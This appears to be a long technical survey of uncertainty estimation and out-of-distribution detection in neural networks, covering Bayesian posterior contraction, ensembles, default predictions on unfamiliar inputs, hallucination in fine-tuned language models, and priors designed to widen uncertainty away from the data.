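The weight on a pixel that is black in every training image keeps its prior distribution, no matter how many images the training set contains. Most weights do affect the training predictions, and their posterior narrows as examples accumulate. This *posterior contraction* can also remove uncertainty about inputs that look nothing like the training data.

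Linear regression is the simplest case. Suppose a model has $k$ uncorrelated features, scaled so that each has an average square of 1 on the training inputs. Each feature's weight has prior variance $\sigma_0^2$, and the labels have noise variance $\sigma^2$. After $n$ examples, the variance of the function at an input with feature vector $\phi(x)$ is approximately

$$v(x)\approx\frac{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2}{1/\sigma_0^2+n/\sigma^2}.$$

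The numerator averages $k$ on familiar inputs, which gives the formula in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* by Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024). If both variances equal 1 and there are 99 examples, a familiar input with a squared feature length of 10 has a variance of 0.1, and a foreign input with a squared length of 40 has a variance of 0.4. With 9,999 examples, the variances fall to 0.001 and 0.004. The model now has almost no uncertainty about either input, but the foreign input still has four times the variance, so a detector that ranks inputs by variance works as well as before.

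Fellaji and colleagues also prove a more general result. If the posterior is exact and labels are independent once the weights are known, a new label $y'$ cannot raise the mutual information at any input $x_*$ on average:

$$I(y_*;w\mid\mathcal D)-\mathbb E_{y'}\big[I(y_*;w\mid\mathcal D,y')\big]=I(y_*;y'\mid\mathcal D)\ge0.$$

The expected fall in uncertainty at $x_*$ equals the information that the new label carries about the label there. In the earlier example with only two possible functions, labels for familiar inputs eventually remove all uncertainty everywhere, whereas in the coin-toss example they remove none. The expected fall is an average over possible labels, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns them, so a surprising label can still raise the uncertainty. If a model assigns 99 per cent probability to one of two functions and new evidence makes both equally likely, its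 uncertainty rises from 0.08 bits to 1 bit wherever the functions give opposite, certain answers.

### Three classes and a growing training set

Li and colleagues tested the last-layer Laplace approximation by taking features from a network trained on ImageNet and fitting a linear layer to classify pictures as aeroplanes, dogs or trucks. As they added training images, the posterior contracted and the model became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, approaching the performance of the MAP estimate.

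The earlier limit on confidence far along a ray explains why, since it depends on the ratio of $u$ to $s$, the growth rates of the logit's mean and standard deviation. The curvature of the loss adds up over the $n$ training examples, so $s$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. If $u$ stays at 1 and $s$ starts at 3, the limit is 63 per cent. It rises to 83 per cent with nine times as much data and exceeds 99.9999 per cent with 900 times as much.

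Li and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty cannot be the right basis for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, because a model with unlimited data would be certain of its weights even though OOD images would still exist. This is convincing for a linear layer on fixed features, where more data narrows the posterior in every direction that the training images use. It is less convincing for a whole network, whose posterior can stay wide in directions that familiar data never reach. The experiment shows only that the Bayesian model loses its advantage over an ordinary one, not that it does worse.

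### The epistemic uncertainty hole

Larger networks can fit the same data in more ways, so one might expect them to be more uncertain. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ensembles of ten networks and with Monte Carlo dropout (30 passes per prediction). They varied the number of training images and the width of the two hidden layers.

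On MNIST, uncertainty fell as the training set grew, but it also fell as the network widened. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty was low in large networks trained on few images, where the researchers had expected it to peak. They call this region the "epistemic uncertainty hole". An ensemble of ten ResNet-18 networks, a standard convolutional design, behaved similarly. Below about a thousand training images, its uncertainty rose as the training set grew. The problem did not show up in accuracy, since the wider networks were somewhat more accurate.

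The hole also affected the detection of unfamiliar inputs. When Fellaji and Pennerath tested the CIFAR-10 models on images of house numbers, the AUROC fell below 0.5 for large networks trained on little data, meaning that the models were typically less uncertain about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones. The same happened for small networks trained on a lot of data, and the researchers could not explain why. Large networks trained on a lot of data detected the house numbers well.

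In their follow-up, Fellaji and colleagues counted how often a step to a larger training set lowered the uncertainty and how often a step to a larger network raised it:

| Method | Training set | More data lowered uncertainty | Larger network raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | MNIST | 100% | 0% |
| Deep ensemble | SVHN | 88% | 17% |
| Deep ensemble | CIFAR-10 | 42% | 15% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | MNIST | 100% | 0% |
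| Monte Carlo dropout | SVHN | 92% | 0% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | CIFAR-10 | 77% | 12% |

They blame poor approximation of the posterior, because their theorem rules out a rise in uncertainty with more data under exact inference. This explanation is plausible but does not strictly follow, because the theorem averages over labels drawn from the model's predictive distribution, and real labels may differ from those. The theorem also covers only the effect of data, not network size. As width goes to infinity, a BNN with suitably scaled weights approaches a GP with a fixed posterior variance, which suggests that exact uncertainty should level off. The steady decline in the approximations' uncertainty with width is hard to reconcile with that.

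Fellaji and colleagues restored both trends almost completely by training each ensemble member with a slight bias towards a different class, equivalent to adding one false example for every 20 real ones. This raised the average AUROC across all network and training set sizes from 0.69 to 0.74 for CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 0.88 to 0.86 for MNIST. Restoring the expected trends in uncertainty therefore does not guarantee better detection.

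### Why wide networks agree

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that a wide network behaves like an average of many smaller ones. Averaging reduces variance. If the outputs of independent networks at some input have a variance of 1, the averages of separate groups of 16 have a variance of 1/16. Two wide networks could therefore produce similar outputs even if the parts within each produce different ones.

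Kirsch first confirmed the effect for explicit averages by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, their average predictions disagreed far less, and the AUROC for detecting house numbers fell modestly. Kirsch then searched a single wide network for ten different subsets of weights that each classified digits well. These subsets disagreed nearly as much as a separately trained ensemble. This result fits the hypothesis, but Kirsch does not treat it as proof. The search rewarded the subsets for being different, so it may have created some of the disagreement.

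The same experiments help reconcile the conflicting reports about model size. In ensembles trained on MNIST, wider networks disagreed less on both digits and clothing, and the gap between the two averages shrank, yet the AUROC for detecting clothing improved slightly. As in the regression example, uncertainty can become very small and still rank inputs correctly. When an engineer moves to a larger model, a safeguard with a fixed threshold could therefore stop working, while one recalibrated on familiar inputs might improve.

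### Bayesian scores with 5,000 images or fewer

Contraction suggests that Bayesian methods should help most when data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained small convolutional networks on up to 5,000 MNIST digits. Their BNN had a separate Gaussian for each weight, and they averaged 500 samples for each prediction. The table gives the AUROC averaged over four out-of-distribution datasets: clothing, two sets of handwritten characters, and printed letters.

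| Training images | Ordinary network, entropy | BNN, predictive entropy | BNN, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.468 | 0.858 | 0.867 |
| 1,000 | 0.733 | 0.918 | 0.904 |
| 5,000 | 0.794 | 0.956 | 0.953 |

As the training set grew, the BNN's advantage in entropy shrank from 0.39 to 0.16, which is what contraction would suggest. But the BNN's own detection improved with more data, the opposite of what Li and colleagues observed. One likely reason is that Raina and Schmah trained the whole network, so extra images also improved its features, whereas Li and colleagues kept the features fixed.

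The comparison probably overstates the benefit of averaging over weights. With 500 images, the BNN was also much more accurate than the ordinary network (92.6 against 84.2 per cent), so some of its advantage may come from the prior reducing overfitting. The ordinary network's average AUROC is also unusually low because it scored 0.145 on one character collection.

The advantage nearly disappeared when both models started from pretrained weights. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a prior centred on weights learned from ImageNet, the BNN's predictive entropy had an average AUROC of 0.912, compared with 0.905 for the ordinary network's entropy. Mutual information reached only 0.687. Raina and Schmah suspect that their simple Gaussian prior limited how well the BNN could represent epistemic uncertainty.

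### When the network grows with its data

In practice, engineers often enlarge the network as they collect more data, and then the posterior may not contract at all. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, studied this in regression networks with one hidden layer. They restricted the hidden layer to a finite list of weight settings $\Theta_1,\dots,\Theta_J$ and gave the last layer a Gaussian prior. The predictive distribution then has an exact formula:

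$$p(y_*\mid x_*,\mathcal D)=\sum_{j=1}^J p(\Theta_j\mid\mathcal D)\,p(y_*\mid x_*,\mathcal D,\Theta_j).$$

The prediction is a mixture of Gaussians, one for each setting of the hidden layer. Each Gaussian comes from ordinary Bayesian linear regression and is weighted by how well that hidden layer explains the data. Fisher and Marzouk constructed 1,000 settings that fitted the training data equally well but could give clearly different predictions for a new input, so an approximation built around one of them would be overconfident.

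They then increased the number of training examples, input variables and hidden units in proportion. The predictive variance did not shrink, and for a fixed ratio of hidden units to examples it increased. Under this scaling, the number of weights grows faster than the number of examples. With as many hidden units as inputs and 0.7 examples per input, a network with 10 inputs has 110 weights and 7 examples, while one with 1,000 inputs has about a million weights and 700 examples. Li and colleagues' linear layer had a fixed number of weights, so extra images could determine them ever more precisely.

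Lasting uncertainty does not necessarily help detect unfamiliar inputs. Fisher and Marzouk drew their test inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs, so their model remained uncertain about familiar inputs too. They also chose a prior concentrated on parameter settings that fit the data equally well. Their result shows that an overparameterised BNN can fail to become confident, but a different prior could change the result.

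### Larger pretrained vision models

Pretraining on larger datasets teaches a network more features, which may separate foreign images from familiar ones even if the uncertainty is no better. Li and colleagues compared twelve vision models, up to the very large ViT-G/14 DINOv2, pretrained on images from the internet. As before, they estimated the best achievable performance by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images.

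Even with the largest model, this classifier's AUROC for separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD was more than 0.05 below a perfect score. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible error, and it shrank very slowly as models grew. The best of six practical detectors did worse at every model size. The term "irreducible" is too strong in one respect, because a non-linear classifier might find information in the features that a linear one misses.

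### Making part of a language model Bayesian

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or part of a word, given the text so far. Models with billions of weights are too large for most methods of posterior inference, so researchers usually make only a small part of them Bayesian. The most common choice is an adapter from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method of fine-tuning that leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

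$$W=W_0+BA.$$

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix. A Bayesian version puts a probability distribution over $A$, $B$ or both and averages the predictions from several samples of the weights. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports that its method needed 1.23 times the training time of an ordinary adapter and almost no extra memory. Predictions took about 1.5 times as long with two samples and 2.8 times as long with four.

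Reversion to the prior has an unusual meaning here because common versions centre the adapter's prior on zero. A model that reverted to it would give roughly the pretrained model's answer, with some random variation. The pretrained weights have no distribution, so if they produce a confident wrong answer, the adapter's prior gives no reason for that confidence to disappear.

Another option in a mixture-of-experts model is to make the routers Bayesian. Routers are the small layers that choose which few of the model's many subnetworks, or experts, process each token. In the thesis *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, Li (2025) compared several ways of doing this on a model with 3 billion parameters and tested which routers to treat. Applying Monte Carlo dropout to the last router alone gave an average AUROC of 0.762, while applying it to the routers whose decisions changed most under small disturbances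 gave 0.793, which suggests that treating only the last layer is not always enough.

### What is unfamiliar after pretraining

For a digit classifier, "far from the data" means far from one known training set. A fine-tuned language model has two training sets, the small one used for fine-tuning and the much larger body of text used for pretraining, so a question far from the fine-tuning data can still resemble the pretraining text.

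Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, argue that pretraining undermines the usual test, in which researchers fine-tune a model on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and then test it on other question sets. The results depend mostly on what the model learned in pretraining. On ARC-Challenge, one of the usual sets, a pretrained model answered 91.2 per cent of questions correctly before fine-tuning and 91.8 per cent after fine-tuning on that same set.

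They therefore also tested medical images with added noise. Under the heaviest noise, ordinary adapters still assigned high probability to their wrong answers, while the predictions of several Bayesian adapters had much higher entropy. But temperature scaling, which divides an ordinary model's logits by a constant chosen on validation data, was competitive. In another experiment, Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on increasingly large sets of common-sense questions. Bayesian adapters had better calibration and likelihood when the set was small, but the results of all methods converged as it grew, as in the image experiments.

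Li found a clearer benefit from Bayesian routers. After fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, the ordinary model's entropy separated those questions from medical exam questions with an AUROC of 0.762, and the best Bayesian router raised this to 0.853. The uncertainty of the router's raw scores did almost as well, at 0.844. The entropy of its choice of experts barely improved, from 0.679 to 0.692, so random routing alone was not enough to make that entropy a strong signal.

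Samplawski and colleagues measured the average entropy of wrong answers, which temperature scaling can raise directly, while Li measured how well entropy ranks two sets of questions, which rescaling usually changes little. Temperature scaling may therefore be unable to match Li's gain, though Li did not test this. It is also unclear how much of the gain reflects unfamiliarity, because medical exam questions are harder than elementary science questions and a model could be uncertain about them for that reason alone.

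### Disagreement between separately pretrained models

Separately pretrained models avoid the limits of a shared backbone. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared pairs of public models of similar size, as well as small models they trained themselves. They measured disagreement by the *spread*, the amount by which pooling the members' predictions lowers the loss below the members' average. It fell with the number of parameters $N$ as

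$$\text{spread}\propto N^{-\gamma},\qquad\gamma\approx0.08\text{ to }0.20.$$

Making a model ten times larger reduces the spread to between 63 and 83 per cent of its original value. More training data had little effect after an initial phase. The spread was higher on specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, but it also fell there as models grew.

This slow decline is much milder than the collapse in the image experiments. As with Kirsch's digit classifiers, disagreement shrank without becoming less useful. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated how far each prediction was from the best possible one by comparing it with a stronger reference model's prediction. Among the larger public models, spread predicted this distance better than a single model's entropy did. They also estimated that spread accounts for a growing share of the avoidable loss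 as models grow, because the rest of that loss falls faster. The size of this trend depends on an uncertain estimate of how predictable text is.

Sharing most of the training removes much of the spread between models. In the small models, two copies that separated halfway through training had about 63 per cent less spread than independent runs. When the copies separated after five eighths of the training, adapter pairs had only a quarter to a half of the spread of pairs in which all weights kept changing. Using the fitted law for shared training, that is roughly 8 to 15 per cent of the spread between independent models.

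This may explain why Samplawski and colleagues found that the better Bayesian adapters often outperformed deep ensembles, even though ensembles did well in the image benchmarks. Their ensembles consisted of ten adapters on the same pretrained model, so differences between the members' predictions could not reflect uncertainty about the pretrained weights.

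## Why ordinary trained networks drift towards an average answer

Most neural networks have a single set of weights, so they have no posterior samples that could disagree about an unfamiliar input. Their predictions still tend to become less confident on such inputs. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) note that an ordinary classifier's confidence detects out-of-distribution images with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99 on common benchmarks. Methods designed to capture epistemic uncertainty typically raise the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.05.

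Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose a more general pattern for high-dimensional inputs such as images and text. As inputs become less familiar, predictions often approach a single constant value. That value is usually close to the optimal constant solution, the best prediction for a network that ignores its input:

$$f^*_{\text{constant}}=\arg\min_{f}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathcal L(f,y_i).$$

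Here $\mathcal L$ is the training loss and $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are the training labels. The training inputs do not appear in the formula. The solution depends on the loss:

| Training loss | Optimal constant solution |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | The class frequencies in the training set |
| Squared error | The mean training label |
| Gaussian likelihood | The mean and variance of the training labels |

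For example, suppose a training set contains three houses that sold for 200,000, 300,000 and 400,000. A model trained with squared error would drift towards 300,000 with no indication of uncertainty. A model trained with the Gaussian likelihood, which predicts a spread as well as a price, would drift towards 300,000 with a standard deviation of about 82,000.

### Eight datasets and three losses

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, including photographs of objects, skin lesions and faces, and Amazon reviews. They then tested the networks on shifted versions of the same tasks, such as sketches in place of photographs, blurred faces, or reviews by new users. The correct labelling rule stayed the same, so these are covariate shifts rather than new classes like the aeroplane.

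They measured unfamiliarity by training a separate simple classifier to tell the shifted data from the training data. The *OOD score* is the average probability this classifier gives that the shifted examples came from the shifted set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. They measured the distance from each prediction to the optimal constant solution with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or with squared error for models trained with squared error. For all three losses, predictions were closer to the constant on datasets with higher OOD scores.

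With equally common classes, the classification results add little to the known fact that entropy rises on unfamiliar inputs. The divergence from an even split over $C$ classes is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,\text{even split})=\log_2C-H(p),$$

so it falls exactly when the entropy $H(p)$ rises. A network could achieve this just by producing smaller numbers. The Gaussian models are better evidence, because their predicted variance grew with the shift, and smaller outputs would not explain that.

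The evidence for text is weaker than for images. The Amazon reviews were the only text dataset, and the model trained on them was the only transformer. To strengthen the shift, Kang and colleagues kept only misclassified reviews from the new users. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have brought the predictions closer to the constant. All the results are averages over datasets, so individual inputs may still have received confident predictions.

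### Weak features and constant terms

Each layer of a network multiplies its incoming features $\phi(x)$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a bias vector $b$, which is the same for every input. If the product $W\phi(x)$ becomes small, the biases determine most of the output.

Kang and colleagues argue that this happens because training leaves the weight matrices close to *low rank*, meaning they respond strongly to only a few directions in feature space. Suppose a matrix multiplies one direction by 10 and discards everything else. A feature vector of length 1 in that direction produces an output of length 10, one at an angle of 60° produces an output of length 5, and one at a right angle produces an output of zero.

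They checked this explanation on networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. As they rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs, a smaller share of the feature vector lay in the directions that the next matrix amplified most. In the later layers, $\lVert W\phi(x)\rVert^2$ fell relative to its value on familiar images, and this drop grew from layer to layer. If each of five layers passed on 80 per cent as much signal as it does for a familiar image, about a third of the usual signal would remain after the fifth.

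Finally, they set the features near the end of the network to zero, so the output came only from the remaining biases. This output closely matched the optimal constant solution. They found similar patterns in a larger ImageNet network and in smaller networks with and without normalisation layers.

Suppose the cat-dog classifier trained on 900 cats and 100 dogs has a final bias of 2.2 in the logit, which corresponds to 90 per cent cat. A clear cat adds 5 to the logit and a clear dog subtracts 5. If an unfamiliar picture produces features at most a tenth as strong, the logit stays between 1.7 and 2.7, so the classifier gives "cat" a probability of between 85 and 94 per cent whatever the picture shows.

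It is less clear why the biases should encode the training average. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) links bias terms to networks' tendency to learn the best constant answer early in training. The later layers might therefore keep that answer while the network learns to adjust its output for familiar inputs.

Pearce and colleagues had described the weakening of features two years earlier. They treat a deep network as a filter that keeps the features useful for separating its classes and removes everything else. In one test, they gave a digit classifier about 100 million random black-and-white patterns. The patterns it classified most confidently all contained digit-like features.

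They also derive a simplified formula for a classifier's confidence with $C$ classes:

$$\text{confidence}=\frac{1}{1+(C-1)\exp\!\big(-\lVert z\rVert\,(\tfrac{1}{C-1}+\cos\theta)\big)}.$$

Here $z$ is the final feature vector and $\theta$ is its angle to the weight vector of the closest class. The formula assumes evenly spaced weight vectors and no biases. With ten classes and $\cos\theta=0.9$, a feature vector of length 10 gives 99.96 per cent confidence. Halving the length still gives 95 per cent, and a length of 2 gives 46 per cent. The feature vector may therefore have to shrink considerably before the network becomes much less confident.

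### What the theorem assumes

Kang and colleagues prove a version of the shrinking result for a fully connected, two-class ReLU network without biases. Their proof assumes that the inputs have length at most 1 and that training follows gradient descent with infinitely small steps on an exponential loss. It also assumes that the network is deeper and wider than another network that fits the data, and that training reaches the smallest weights that classify every example by a fixed margin.

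Under these conditions, every weight matrix is close to rank one, so each layer has a single direction that matters. Suppose that at some layer the features of unfamiliar inputs have an average component of at most $\epsilon$ in that direction. The average size of the output then satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,|f(x)|\ \lesssim\ C_0\Big(\epsilon+C_2^{-1/L}\sqrt{\tfrac{L+1}{L}}\Big),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, and $C_0$ and $C_2$ are constants. The theorem does not show that unfamiliar inputs miss the important direction. Kang and colleagues offer that as a hypothesis, supported by their measurements.

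The bound is also weaker than the accompanying explanation suggests. With $C_2=1$, the second term in the brackets is 1.05 for ten layers and 1.005 for a hundred, so the bound does not approach zero as depth increases. An earlier step in the proof has a tighter term that does approach zero. With its constant set to 1, that term would be 0.32 for ten layers and 0.10 for a hundred.

In a separate result, for a network whose only bias is in the last layer, that bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. It therefore reflects the training average only if those examples have the same class proportions as the whole training set. If five cats and five dogs lie closest to the boundary, the bias is zero, and the network predicts a 50–50 split when features are weak, even if nine tenths of the training pictures show cats.

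### Unfamiliar inputs with strong features

Some unfamiliar inputs produce larger features than familiar ones. Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits with an adversarial attack, which changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. The altered digits were less familiar by the paper's OOD score, but their features were larger in every layer and the predictions moved away from the constant. An attacker can therefore create unfamiliar inputs that don't push the network towards its average answer.

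The drift towards the constant can also fail without an attacker. When Kang and colleagues blurred the faces in photographs, a network that estimated people's ages drifted towards the constant. When they replaced random pixels with extreme values instead, the features grew and the network predicted higher ages. They suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

Other studies disagree about whether OOD images generally produce smaller features. *DAVIS* (2026) reports that familiar images have higher average and maximum activations than OOD images across most feature dimensions. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, argue that this pattern is not a general rule and that the earlier evidence came mostly from simple networks trained for unusually long. In one strong ImageNet model, they found that feature length varied widely between familiar classes and even within them.

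This variation also affects detectors that measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes. In that model, the detector tended to classify images with short feature vectors as familiar. When Müller and Hein rescaled all feature vectors to the same length, detection improved for 41 of 44 models, and the average false positive rate fell from 42.5 to 34.9 per cent. Much of the useful information is therefore in the direction of the feature vectors, and designers cannot rely on length alone to detect unfamiliar inputs.

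### Why scaling an input has the opposite effect

The drift towards an average is consistent with the proof by Hein and colleagues that scaling up an input makes a ReLU classifier certain, because the two results concern different kinds of distance. Pearce and colleagues use "far" for unfamiliar images whose pixels stay within the normal range, whereas Hein and colleagues consider inputs scaled up without limit.

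Suppose an unfamiliar picture contributes only −0.05 to the cat-dog classifier's logit, while the final bias is still 2.2. If the earlier layers have no biases, multiplying the picture by $\alpha$ multiplies this contribution by $\alpha$:

| Scale $\alpha$ | Contribution of the picture | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | 90% cat |
| 10 | −0.5 | 85% cat |
| 100 | −5 | 94% dog |
| 1,000 | −50 | Almost 100% dog |

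At normal brightness the bias determines the output, but when the input is scaled up enough, even a weak feature has more effect than the bias. Kang and colleagues exclude this case from their theorem by limiting the norm of the inputs.

The filtering that weakens features has little opportunity to occur when inputs have few dimensions. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* shows that the output of a trained ReLU network quickly becomes linear as the input moves outward along a ray. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on $x^2$ between −3 and 3, where the average value is 3. At $x=200$, a network with GELU activations returned about 1,100, far from both the average and the true value of 40,000. A network with sigmoid units levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, so a bounded output need not settle at the training average.

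Ziomek and colleagues suggest two reasons why networks with many input variables behave differently. They prove that a network's output grows without limit under certain conditions, but those conditions rarely hold in very high dimensions because most pairs of training inputs are nearly at right angles. The kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network is also almost constant for inputs of moderate length, and most unfamiliar inputs may fall in that range.

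Rocha and colleagues regard both results as correct in their own settings, but they consider the drift towards a constant more dangerous in one respect, because users are less likely to question a plausible average than an absurdly large number. If a model of house prices returns 300,000 for a castle, a user may not notice that the estimate reflects almost nothing about the building.

Transformers that read tables can also end up giving a constant answer. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyses pretrained models that predict labels for new rows from a table of labelled examples. It assumes that the model gives almost equal attention to all the examples when a row is sufficiently unfamiliar. Under this assumption, the model makes the same prediction for every such row, so its accuracy on these rows equals the share of them that have the predicted label. The proof does not show that this constant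 prediction is the optimal one.

### When the average answer is to abstain

If a designer can predict where a network will drift, the designer can try to make that answer a safe one. Kang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a reward of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained a network with squared error to predict the reward for each option and chose the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for always choosing a particular class is

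$$0.1\times1+0.9\times(-4)=-3.5.$$

The optimal constant solution is therefore −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. As the researchers added noise to photographs of cars, the predicted rewards approached these values and the model abstained more often. A standard classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was not the best action for any training image. The two models earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward model increasingly outperformed the classifier as the noise grew. The researchers found the same pattern on three other image datasets.

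The comparison favours the reward model because the standard classifier had no rule for abstaining when its confidence was low. With these rewards, answering has a positive expected reward only when confidence is above 80 per cent, and the classifier could have used that threshold. The researchers did build a classifier that abstains at low confidence, but they calibrated it on the shifted images to estimate the best achievable result. They do not present reward prediction as the best method of abstaining.

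The method is also safe only if abstaining is the best constant answer. With 900 cats and 100 dogs, always answering "cat" gets an average reward of $0.9-0.4=0.5$, compared with 0 for abstaining. A reward model trained on that set would drift towards answering "cat" for the aeroplane.

### How this differs from reversion to the prior

The optimal constant solution depends on the training labels, whereas a prior is fixed before training. If engineers retrain the cat-dog classifier on 500 cats and 500 dogs, the constant moves from 90 to 50 per cent cat, but the prior stays the same. An ordinary network also has no posterior samples to compare, so a user who sees 90 per cent cat cannot tell whether the picture shows a slightly blurred cat or something unlike the training data.

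The border pixels of MNIST training images are always black, so the data don't determine how a network should respond to a mark there. Such a mark leaves the MAP network's answer unchanged, while the BNN becomes uncertain because its sampled networks respond to the mark in different ways.

Drift could also make disagreement within an ensemble less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. If all the members approach the same constant, they agree more as inputs become less familiar. This would fit Kurniawan and colleagues' experiments on carbon structures, where disagreement levelled off or fell while the error kept growing, although saturated hidden units might also explain that result.

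### Unfamiliar questions and language models

A fine-tuned language model can have a different default answer for questions it knows nothing about. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this default comes from the fine-tuning examples that require knowledge the pretrained model lacks. The model cannot easily learn the correct answer to each of these, but it can still reduce its loss with a "blind guess" that works best across all of them:

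$$g^*=\arg\min_{g}\sum_{i\in U}\mathcal L(g,s_i).$$

Here $U$ is the set of unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, $g$ is a single prediction used for all of them, and $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for example $i$. The formula is the optimal constant solution for those examples alone.

Kang and colleagues tested the idea on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They measured how unfamiliar a question was by how badly the pretrained model answered it when given a few examples. They fine-tuned one model on multiple-choice data in which all four letters were equally common as answers. They fine-tuned another on data that differed only in the unfamiliar examples, half of which had the answer B and half C. On unfamiliar test questions, the first model's predictions approached an even split over the four letters, and the second's an even split between B and C.

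The researchers then fine-tuned models on trivia questions with short written answers. When the unfamiliar training examples had the target answer "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" answers were assigned to training examples at random, the model's use of the phrase did not depend on familiarity, so the pattern depended on pairing the phrase with questions the model could not answer.

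Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn higher rewards, had a similar effect. A correct answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among four options scored −1.75 on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model increasingly guessed when abstaining also scored −3, and increasingly abstained when abstaining scored 0.

The default can also distort the reward used in reinforcement learning. Developers often train a separate *reward model* to score answers, including answers with unfamiliar claims. If the unfamiliar examples in its training data mostly have high scores, it will overrate invented facts, and reinforcement learning may then lead the language model to invent more. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a conservative reward model on answers written by the same pretrained model. The pretrained model tends to make mistakes on unfamiliar subjects, so the unfamiliar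 examples mostly had low scores.

| Training method | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

These experiments test a narrower kind of unfamiliarity than the image experiments. The test questions came from the same distribution as the fine-tuning questions and differed only in whether the pretrained model could already answer them. An entirely new type of question might not produce the same default response. Kang and colleagues also leave open how models respond to partly familiar questions, where a model may have learned enough to give a detailed answer but not a correct one.

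## Training and designing networks to be uncertain away from the data

An ordinary network's default prediction on unfamiliar inputs is a by-product of its loss and training labels. A designer can instead decide in advance how uncertain the network should be on such inputs. Some methods train the network on artificial or real examples from outside the training data. Others change the prior or the architecture so that uncertainty grows with distance from the data, or so that the network assigns unfamiliar inputs to an extra class. All of these methods add information that the training data do not contain, so they depend on the designer's assumptions about unfamiliar inputs.

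### Artificial points near the data

Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, create outside points by adding random noise to the training inputs, $\tilde x=x+\epsilon$. They train the model with the loss

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\mathbb E_{x,y}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{\tilde x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{prior}}(\tilde y\mid\tilde x)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(\tilde y\mid\tilde x)\big)\Big].$$

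The first term rewards a good fit to the data. The second penalises the model if its prediction at a noisy input differs from a wide Gaussian chosen by the designer. The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms. The Gaussian is centred on the original label, so the model learns to widen its error bars without moving its central prediction.

This penalty is much larger for overconfidence than for excess caution. If the chosen Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1 and the model predicts the same mean, the penalty is about 47 when the model's standard deviation is 0.1, but only 1.8 when it is 10.

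The noise produces only inputs near the training data. Hafner and colleagues assume that uncertainty learned there extends to inputs farther away. Their one-dimensional experiments support this assumption, but no theorem guarantees it. It looks weaker for images, because adding independent noise to the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph gives a grainy picture of the same object, and the network should ideally stay confident about that picture.

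In the main experiment, models predicted flight delays from eight variables, starting with ten labelled flights and choosing ten more at a time. The noise prior kept a mean-field BNN from overfitting the few examples it had. With all 700,000 flights, the noise prior no longer helped, and the typical error was 24.7 minutes with it and 24.6 without it.

In *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022) compared nine methods on 24 regression datasets, some with gaps in the training data. Noise contrastive priors never gave the most accurate mean prediction. They attribute this to training the mean and the uncertainty jointly, so they train the mean first and then a separate network for the variance.

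To place their artificial points, they estimate the density $\hat p$ of the training inputs and move copies of those inputs downhill:

$$\hat x\leftarrow\hat x-\eta\,\nabla\hat p(\hat x).$$

With two clusters of unit width at −2 and 2, a point that starts at −1 moves to the middle of the gap, and one that starts at −3 moves outwards. The loss pulls the predicted noise level at the final positions towards a prior, which requires no labels. These points brought the model closer to its prior on 23 of the 24 datasets. But the method had the best log-likelihood on only two, while a mean-field BNN had the best on 11. The method also needs a reasonable density estimate, which is hard to obtain for inputs such as photographs.

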